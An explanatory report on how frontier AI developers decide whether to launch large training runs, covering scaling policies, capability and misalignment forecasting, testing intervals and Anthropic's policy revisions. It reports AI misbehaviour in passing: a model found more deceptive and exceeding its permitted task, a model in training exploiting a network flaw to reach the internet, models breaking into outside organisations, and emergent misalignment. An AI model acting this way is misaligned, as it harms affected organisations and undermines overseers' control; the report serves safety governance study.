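# How frontier AI companies decide whether to start a large training run

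## What is decided when a company launches a large training run?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) are the best-known companies that build them. A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that determines how it responds to an input. A training run is one continuous computation that produces or changes those weights. The largest runs occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and someone in the company has to agree to each one before it begins.

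Outsiders have rarely been able to observe the launch of a large training run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observed that until recently governments learned of a new frontier model only when its developer announced it or chose to notify them. Belfield described a frontier run as "preceded by a lot of planning and internal checks" and said that only a few companies could attempt one, once or twice a year.

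### From trial runs to release

Before training a large model, researchers train small ones to learn which ideas deserve more computing power and to forecast how a larger model would perform. These experiments are often called "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. Together they cost far more than the run they prepare for. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models. That estimate covers one company in one year and rests partly on press reports, though Epoch AI has since found a similar pattern at other developers. Research leads routinely decide, after seeing the results of a small experiment, not to scale it up.

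The team then settles the training data and the model's design. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a list of possible safety practices for that year's AI Safety Summit, lists questions that need care at this stage, including which models to develop, which datasets to use and how much security a model needs during development. Someone can reject a dataset or design choice and still let the run go ahead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that before Anthropic builds a significant algorithmic advance into training, it now assesses whether the advance is safe and whether people could still monitor the resulting model.

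Next, the company reserves the cluster, a large group of chips wired together to work as a single machine. A frontier run takes a large fraction of a company's computing power while it lasts, so reserving the cluster means turning down other projects. This is a natural place for a go/no-go review, where named people must approve the run before work continues.

The company then begins pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Engineers periodically save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, which let managers stop a run that disappoints or worries them and resume it later without losing everything.

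In a reinforcement learning (RL) run, the model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a code interpreter, and software adjusts the model's weights based on how the attempts are graded. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still described this stage in 2024 mainly in terms of people scoring a model's answers. RL runs have since become large enough to need their own approval. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that in August 2026 it kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and tests. One pretrained model can be the starting point for several RL runs, so "the start of training" may refer to several dates, and the company can decide against a run at each one.

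The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff and systems use the model before its public release, which may never happen. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that Anthropic has begun an experimental rule under which it waits 14 days after training a new model before anyone may use it for research into the next model's capabilities. The last stage is release to customers, usually after tests by the company and by outside bodies. If the company decides not to go ahead, the public is most likely to notice at this stage.

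### Training gates and release gates

A training gate is a go/no-go review that governs starting or continuing a training run. A release gate governs making a finished model available outside the company. A company can decide against release and still continue training, though public debate often confuses the two decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the task it had permission to do. The company still hoped to put the same base model through further RL runs, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator Zvi.

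Companies' written rules differ in which decisions they cover. Many developers publish a scaling policy, a set of rules that links a model's capabilities to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies as they stood in December 2025. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions for deployment only, Magic and NVIDIA had them for development only, and Cohere had neither.

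A policy that covers both development and deployment can set a different trigger for each. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for extra safeguards. At the "High" level, the company must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys the model. At the "Critical" level, it must also do so during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Other OpenAI documents are narrower in scope. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote with Californian and European law in mind, applies its risk process to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally". The guidelines OpenAI issued on 29 September 2026 cover only RL training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted.

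*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "deployment" as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, which includes a company's own use. Under this definition, a promise not to deploy a system rules out using it internally for such tasks as well as releasing it to the public.

### Two questions at the moment of launch

Whoever approves a large training run must decide whether it is the best use of the cluster. Every company faces this choice because chips are scarce and a cluster busy with one run cannot do another. According to Core Memory, a technology publication, much of this decision at OpenAI falls to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, who sets priorities while colleagues beg for more chips. The summary of its December 2025 interview with him, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), mentions ranking some 300 internal research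 projects. Companies do not always choose a bigger run. OpenAI had raised training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* treats GPT-5 as the exception.

The safety question is whether the company may make this model at all, under the protections it has in place. A company could approve the budget and start training without asking this, and consider safety only when deciding whether to release the model. Amodei's recent proposals for legislation include a duty to assess risks in alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), monitoring and security before training begins. This suggests he doesn't think every developer already does so reliably.

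Only part of the safety decision is public. The scaling policies set out conditions for it, and in the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced particular runs that they had held back. Runs ordinarily go ahead, and much less is public about who approved those runs, what they read beforehand, and whether anyone objected. OpenAI's fullest recent account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Training belongs to the research stage, so the review for leaving that stage happens when the model already exists.

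The two decisions can also look alike from outside. When Anthropic let the expected 2024 date for Claude Opus 3.5 lapse, Amodei said only that the model would come at some point. The Decoder covered this alongside reports of disappointing results at OpenAI and Google. An outsider had no good way to tell whether Anthropic was hesitating for commercial or technical reasons or over safety.

### Why training can matter before any release

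According to the UK government's 2023 document, developing a high-risk system can lead to harm if the system leaks, someone steals it, or it causes damage while the company is using it internally.

Theft is the clearest case, because once the weights exist, a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters and account checks that protect a public version, even if the company decides not to release it. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company yet met the third of the RAND research institute's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Companies have worked on security since then. Mathur reports that Anthropic has built highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

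Staff also start using a model well before customers do. OpenAI's employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. With that access, a model that misbehaves can reach the company's own systems.

A model that trains with tools can affect real systems during the run. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfigured network service and gained limited internet access. This risk arises mainly in RL. During ordinary pretraining, a model predicts data and has no tools to act with, so the concern about starting that stage is mostly about the model it will produce.

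The better-known incidents of 2026 are less directly relevant. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists intrusions into outside organisations by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, but those happened in tests, which require only a usable checkpoint. Such incidents are a reason to control everything a company does with an unreleased model, but they would not by themselves justify holding back a pretraining run.

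Developers often learn what a system can do only after training it, as Belfield notes, so a developer that starts a run and examines the checkpoints will know more than it did beforehand. But it can rely on stopping when the checkpoints look dangerous only if it tests often enough to catch a new ability before the weights that carry it are stored on a poorly protected server. The UK document recommends deliberately conservative thresholds so that developers do not overshoot the real ones. A team will also probably find it harder to abandon a run after spending two months and a fortune on it than to decide not to start.

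### What a delay costs

To illustrate the scale with invented figures, suppose a run uses 100,000 chips for six weeks and each chip costs $2 an hour. The cluster would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $200 million in total. OpenAI has committed to spend roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. At that rate, it would spend $200 million in about a day and a half.

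The 200 million is also closer to the maximum loss than to the likely one, because the company can put the hardware to other uses. Managers can use the chips for the experiments that already take up most research computing, use them to serve customers, or rent them out, as SpaceX does to Anthropic and Google. Reassigning chips is harder when a company pauses whole categories of work. After one of its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused many kinds of research computing until it could secure them, and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

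A company that delays a training run cannot recover the time it loses to its rivals. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI has made the same complaint about its September pause and offered it as a reason for industry-wide standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Both companies have an interest in describing their caution as a sacrifice, but the reasoning holds up, and it means that how much a delay hurts a company depends heavily on whether its competitors delay too.

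### How far to trust the evidence

A published policy is good evidence of what a company has promised, but it doesn't show whether staff followed it on a particular run, and the company can rewrite it. System cards, which developers issue with a new model to describe its tests, are better evidence of what companies do in practice. But they generally appear at launch, so they are mostly evidence about the decision to release, and a model that the company shelves may never get one. Companies also write broader risk reports. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found these often revealing and sometimes embarrassing to the companies, but doubted that anyone could set requirements for them that a determined developer would find hard to game.

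Incident reports deserve more trust when someone else saw the same event. For example, Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI attributed it to its own models. Claims about repairs deserve less trust. When the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, the company told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The same caution applies to OpenAI's published history of its models' scores at predicting text. The scores come from its internal code and outsiders cannot check them, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) noted.

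Executives' essays are first-hand and sometimes the only source for a decision, but they are also advocacy. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that argued for legislation, eleven days after his company's stock market debut. It will be easy to check in January whether the run starts then, as he said it would, but readers have only his word that no safety incident prompted the move.

Press reports based on unnamed staff can reveal things that official documents do not contain, such as pressure to finish a review quickly, but readers cannot judge how much the sources saw or whether they hold a grievance. A company's reply sometimes helps. After reports in 2025 that OpenAI had sharply shortened its safety reviews, its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced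 AI capabilities*. In that reply, he defended the quality of the reviews but did not dispute that they had been shortened.

Independent assessors working inside a company could eventually supply better evidence. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November 2026. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Those conversations may be most of the evidence about who approved a run and over whose objections.

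## What evidence can a review use before the model exists?

A safety review usually relies on testing the model. When a company is deciding whether to start pretraining, the new model does not exist yet, so reviewers have to reason from earlier models, small experimental models and forecasts. Reviewers of an RL run can also test the pretrained model that the run will start from.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a procedure for this situation, called a training risk assessment. Its authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The developer first tests weaker models, from earlier training runs or from experiments leading up to the new one, for dangerous abilities and for a tendency to misuse them. It then tries to forecast how the planned model would do on the same tests, looking especially for unwanted traits that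 grow with scale.

If the results are worrying enough, the developer delays the run. It can use the delay to study why the problem arose, or to change the model's design, data or training tasks. It can also train a smaller model than planned. Once a run is under way, researchers repeat the tests at regular intervals and can pause the run. Shevlane and colleagues also advise developers to have other useful work ready for the idle chips and to avoid firm promises to investors or customers about release dates, since both steps make a delay easier to accept.

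A training risk assessment depends on a forecast of how the planned model will differ from its predecessors. A developer that cannot predict those differences is only assessing models it has already built.

### Forecasting a model's loss

Researchers can forecast one property of a large model well, which is its loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower number is better. As training computation grows, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve called a scaling law:

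L(C) = aC⁻ᵇ + c

Here C is the computation used in training, and L(C) is the resulting model's loss. The constant c is the loss that would remain however long training went on, because some text is impossible to predict. The constant a sets the size of the part that training can remove, and b sets how quickly that part shrinks.

To make a forecast, a team trains several small models with the method it intends to use for the large one and records the computation and final loss of each. It finds the values of a, b and c whose curve passes closest to those points. Then it puts the planned run's computation into the formula to get the predicted loss.

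Suppose, with invented figures, that four small runs use 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of computation and reach losses of 3.00, 2.59, 2.26 and 2.00. The formula L = 2C^(−0.1) + 1 fits these results, where L is the loss and C is the computation used. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about a fifth of the loss above 1, which is the part that more computation can reduce. For a planned run of 10 million units, 10,000 times the largest small run, the formula gives a loss of about 1.40.

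The best-known public example of forecasting from smaller models is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's internal code from models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the forecast was very accurate. It also predicted some of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models that used no more than a thousandth of the computation. For this test, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

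The timing of the forecasts limits how much this example can support a decision to launch. OpenAI made the loss forecast shortly after the run started, though without using any partial results, and registered the coding forecasts before training finished. The company wrote that it hoped to register predictions before future large runs began.

The second limitation is that the coding method works only on problems that every small model can solve at least once given enough attempts, because otherwise there is no trend to extend. The abilities that most worry a safety reviewer are likely to be ones that small models do not show at all.

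OpenAI said that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse at this task as they got larger, so extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did better.

### From loss to dangerous abilities

A reviewer can't tell from a loss of 1.40 whether a model can hack into a bank. Researchers disagree about how well they can predict such abilities. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) summarises the dispute: two studies from 2022 found that small models' abilities did not predict those of large ones, while several later studies attributed that result to how the earlier work had scored answers.

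A ten-step task that counts as a success only if every step is right illustrates the scoring argument. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent per step it succeeds about 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent about 60 percent. A team that measures individual steps would see steady improvement and could anticipate an ability that seems to appear suddenly when only completed tasks are counted.

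Better scoring helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which as few as 39 percent of tasks improved reliably with scale, and examines why forecasts from small models so often fail. The team, from Meta and New York University, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) and tested those laws on a model of 268 million.

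The results depended heavily on how thoroughly the researchers had tuned the training settings, such as how far each step of training adjusts the weights. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find a usable scaling law. With 64 they found an imprecise one, and it became accurate only with 256. Even with 256, small errors grew as they extended the curve, and frontier runs are thousands of times larger than anything they trained. They recommend small experiments more for understanding how a design behaves than for exact predictions.

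Lourie and colleagues rely on another finding that bears on launch reviews. Models trained on the same data to the same loss seem to have the same abilities, even when nobody can say beforehand what those abilities will be. So a developer might know quite precisely where on the curve its next model will land and still not know what a model at that point can do. (OpenAI has since proposed perplexity, which is loss on a different scale, as an industry threshold.)

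Researchers can predict a little further ahead by giving small models extra training on the ability in question. The ability then appears in weaker models than it otherwise would, and researchers can fit a law to the point at which it appears. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into how models work internally, Snell and colleagues used this method in 2024 to predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times more computation. That helps a company planning a modest increase, but a run 30 times larger than its last would be well outside the tested range.

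Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, forecast what the best models in general would be able to do by a given date. They compared six methods on 38 existing models by fitting each method to older models and checking it against newer ones. In the most accurate method, they used a model's release date to predict a general measure of its ability, then used that measure to predict its score on a particular test. The typical error was about 8 percentage points. Another method, which used ratings from an online arena where people compare models' answers, was almost as accurate. With it, they predicted that by January 2026 the best models would solve 55 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity test, with a simple setup and 66 percent with a carefully optimised one.

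Reviewers could use a forecast like this to judge roughly what to prepare for, but it describes the industry's progress, not the effect of one company's new data or training method. Pimpale and colleagues also warn that the forecast may be too low because it leaves out the gains models were starting to make by using more computation on each answer.

### Forecasting misbehaviour

A developer also needs to know whether the planned training will make the model behave badly. Training a model on a narrow flaw, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in many unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Developers normally discover this by testing the model after training.

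Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict from the training data how training would change a model's misbehaviour. They wrote more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception. Each question was whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase one kind of misbehaviour. To find the answers, the team trained the models and gave each one multiple-choice questions before and after. They kept back the five strongest models for the final test, since a developer would want to use experience with weaker models to predict how a stronger one will behave.

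The best forecaster had an AI system read the dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly the data pushed a model towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined those ratings with how common the misbehaviour had been in other models and how prone the target model already was to it. Chen and colleagues scored forecasters by how often they gave a higher probability to a case where the problem appeared than to one where it did not. Guessing would score 0.5 on average. The best forecaster scored 0.801, while frontier models asked directly for a prediction scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

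This is a real advance, but a company could not yet approve a run based on it. On a balanced set of cases, the forecaster was right about 70 percent of the time. Each dataset had only 1,000 examples, and multiple-choice answers were used as a proxy for a model's behavior in open-ended use. Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a trained model learns from example answers. They did not test pretraining or RL, the kinds of run a launch review is most likely to consider.

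Early checkpoints offer better evidence, but only after the run has started. In an experiment reported in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers trained models to write insecure code and saved a checkpoint every 5 steps of a 40-step run. On average, the models had learned 93 percent of the task before broader misbehaviour appeared. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill.

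*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a possible warning sign. As researchers increased the share of bad code in the training data, the model began writing bad code slightly before it became misaligned more broadly. The researchers chose the data to cause trouble, so they knew what to look for. A company monitoring an ordinary run would have to test for problems it had not anticipated.

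*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict misbehaviour too rare to show up in ordinary testing. The researchers, mostly from Anthropic, estimated how likely each of 900 test questions was to draw out a harmful answer. They used the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest among 90,000 questions. For misuse, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method needs a trained model, so it cannot help with the decision to start pretraining, but reviewers could use it on a checkpoint or on the model that an RL run will start from.

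### Testing at fixed multiples of compute

Because nobody could reliably predict dangerous abilities, the first scaling policies relied on frequent testing. A company would decide to start a run based on its tests of the previous model, then test the new model each time it had grown by a set amount. After each round of tests, the company would decide whether to continue.

The policies measured growth in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a company that uses three times the computation with a method three times as efficient has increased its effective compute ninefold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training computation a very imperfect proxy for risk. But they recommend it as a first filter for deciding which models need closer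 attention, because companies can measure it easily and know it early.

In December 2023, OpenAI promised to evaluate its frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted in Zvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, testers would first give the model extra training in the dangerous skill, to measure something close to the worst case. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI also promised to forecast how risks would develop, so that it would have time to prepare safety and security measures.

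Anthropic's September 2023 rule called for tests "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training", and every three months to track fine-tuning. In October 2024 the company loosened the rule to say it would routinely check whether six months had passed, or effective compute had grown more than fourfold, since its last full assessment, and conduct a new one if so. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on LessWrong, objected that "routinely" set no firm deadline. Google DeepMind chose a sixfold interval for the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

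Suppose a company has tested its last model, and its next run will reach 32 times that model's effective compute. Leaving aside the time limits, the three intervals would produce these tests:

| Interval | Tests fall at | Growth between the last test and the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI, 2023) | 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times | None |
| 4x (Anthropic, 2023) | 4 and 16 times | 2 times |
| 6x (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 6 times | 5.3 times |

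The next test would fall at 64 times under the fourfold rule and at 36 times under the sixfold rule, both after the run had ended. If the run proceeds at a steady pace, the last test before it ends comes halfway through under the fourfold rule and less than a fifth of the way through under the sixfold rule. The company would presumably test the finished model before releasing it, but by then it would have the weights on its servers.

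SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, preferred OpenAI's shorter interval between tests. It pointed to research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions, emerged fully within a fivefold increase in computation. An equally important ability could therefore appear within a threefold increase, between two of Anthropic's tests.

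All three intervals may be out of date. OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework in April 2025 and, in announcing the change, emphasised automated tests that it could run more often. In May 2025 Anthropic's policy still had preliminary assessments followed by comprehensive ones, but in February 2026 the company rebuilt the policy around published Risk Reports. Anthropic now writes that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind has also revised its framework since 2024.

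### Safety buffers

In 2023, the UK government recommended conservative thresholds, which provide a safety buffer. The company acts at a level below the dangerous one because a model can become more capable between tests.

The longer the interval between tests, the larger the buffer has to be. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60 percent on a cybersecurity test, and each doubling of effective compute adds at most 8 points. A company that tests at every doubling should act at 52 percent. If it tests at every fourfold increase, it should act at 44 percent, and if it tests at every sixfold increase, at about 39 percent. These invented figures assume steady progress, which the in-context learning example gives reason to doubt.

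The buffer also has to cover abilities that the testers failed to bring out. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools, and it solved about 33 percent of the problems on a software engineering test. The best public setup for the same model solved 62.2 percent. A company that had tested only with the simple tools would have needed a buffer of almost 30 percentage points to cover this gap alone.

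Anthropic has relied on such a margin. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team admitted that its testing had missed a significant part of what models could do, but argued that the models were far enough below the thresholds that they were unlikely to cross them. That argument was reasonable at the time, but it no longer holds as models get close to the thresholds.

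SaferAI also warned that a model just below the limit in every category might be more dangerous than one that exceeds a single limit. It added that if a company responds to a failed test by going back to the last checkpoint and changing the training until the model passes, the company may select for models that do well on the test without being any safer.

### Why reinforcement learning weakens these triggers

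RL can change a model's behavior with little additional computation. If pretraining used 100 units and an RL run adds 10, the total has grown by a factor of 1.1, too little to trigger a test under any of the three intervals. But during that run, the model may have learned to use tools, work alone for hours, or cheat on its tasks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes an RL run in which broad misalignment emerged, though after substantially more steps than in supervised fine-tuning.

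Time limits partly solved this problem. Anthropic's three-monthly tests in 2023 would have caught changes from fine-tuning that its fourfold rule missed, but a company can complete an RL run and start using the model in much less than three months. OpenAI's 2025 announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, acknowledged that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs".

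In August 2026, OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The smaller trial runs it did that month closely resemble what Shevlane and colleagues proposed three years earlier. Their value depends on whether a small RL run reveals problems that would appear in a large one, and published forecasting research has barely tested this.

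## What has Anthropic promised to do before training a model, and who decides?

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other leading developers followed with their own policies. That first version required Anthropic to pause scaling if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026. The current policy requires it to delay a training run in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing.

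### The 2023 promises

The original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they were and set out safeguards for each level. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2 and described ASL-3 as the next level of risk.

Anthropic promised to have the right security in place before it trained a more dangerous model, and to define the next safety level in advance. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the second promise as to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on". Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would therefore have to describe the abilities that would put a model at ASL-4 and design "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is getting close to that level. Without that description and those tests, a company could train a model too capable for its ASL-3 safeguards and have no agreed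 way of noticing.

The promise to pause also applied to runs already under way, so the policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. The tests were meant to ensure that a model that passed was at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. At the next test, it would then still need at least 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach that level. The board of directors was to approve the tests in advance.

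Anthropic did not fully keep to these rules. In a history of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it admitted in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step. In one area of risk, staff had relied on rough predictions instead of designing the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Failing to establish the buffer was still a gap, because the buffer was the reason for thinking it safe to continue a run between tests.

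### Looser conditions in 2024 and 2025

In version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic kept its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", so the policy still covered starting a run, continuing it and deploying the model. But the company changed how it would decide which safeguards were adequate. Staff no longer had to use tests specified in advance, and instead had to argue that a model was far enough from the capability thresholds. The board no longer had a role in approving tests, and a general requirement to estimate how further scaling would affect the results replaced the sixfold buffer.

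Anthropic also downgraded one of its triggers. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. From October 2024, this ability only prompted more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that the level of ability it had first specified would not require ASL-3 protection.

Some of these changes had good practical reasons. Anthropic's best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and testing every three months had left teams little time to improve their methods. But the changes also made a decision to train depend more on the judgement of the staff who wrote the argument.

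In version 2.1 (March 2025), Anthropic dropped the promise to define the next safety level first. It explained in the changelog that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. An upgrade can come after a model exists, so this review was not a condition for starting a run.

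Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, and Obsolete reported that the company had not met its original promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the warning-sign evaluations were still missing.

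Anthropic had disclosed the dropped promise only in the policy's changelog and in a marked-up copy. Its website summary left it out and described version 2.1 as "minor updates". The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic seems to have removed the condition while the relevant run was under way or already finished. A model released in May had very probably begun training before the end of March. In the company's defence, it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, because it had not concluded that the model needed them but could not rule it out.

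Version 2.2, also of May 2025, made a smaller change to the security standard. ASL-3 security already did not have to stop the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the new version extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger from weapons advice came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that theft of the weights was less likely to cause this. That reasoning applies better to a released model than to one still in training, which has no public users and faces a risk that comes much more from theft.

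### Why Anthropic gave up the lone pause

Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which no company acting alone can secure the result they all want.

Suppose Anthropic stops training because it cannot adequately protect its next model, while two less careful companies continue. Equally capable models will soon exist anyway, with weaker safeguards. Anthropic will lose access to the most advanced models, which it needs for safety research, and probably some of its influence over rivals and governments. In the policy's words, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

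The company therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the highest threshold, for example, it recommends that developers show even the best-resourced governments could not steal a model's weights to cause a catastrophe. The company itself promises ambitious security projects and comprehensive monitoring of its AI development, but no particular level of safety.

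The argument assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defends that assumption with what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says this works best when Anthropic leads, though he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

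Zvi accepts that Anthropic may draw other companies towards better practices, but argues that it also draws them into a race to build superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers the best practices on offer badly inadequate. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom Zvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects more narrowly that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when a company cannot give enough assurance about risk. This is a strong objection, because a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close and the company is tempted to continue.

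Anthropic's admission in advance that it would probably not keep a promise under that pressure has some merit. But it had options between an unconditional pledge and none. It could have promised to delay for a limited period, or until it had met a particular security standard. Its decision to move its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 suggests that it can tolerate at least a short delay on its own.

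Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Zvi points out that Amodei does not explain how the company would find that out.

### When the policy still requires a delay

The remaining commitments to delay apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, which cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress had doubled in speed, AI itself was a plausible cause, and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further.

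Anthropic explains doubling with an example. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, then at double the rate developers would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

Once Anthropic has such a model, or will have one very soon, it has to delay development and deployment in either of these situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
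- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** It has strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument for their own highly capable models. Anthropic must then at least match their protections, and delay until it does.

Anthropic rewrote the policy because of a situation in which both it and a careless rival are about to train highly capable models. In that situation, Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful, so it has no obligation to delay. Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards when the cost is similar, but this does not necessarily require a delay either. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

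The company revised the research threshold again in version 3.4, in July 2026. It would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would be without them. The company's reasoning is that other factors could keep slowing progress by a similar amount.

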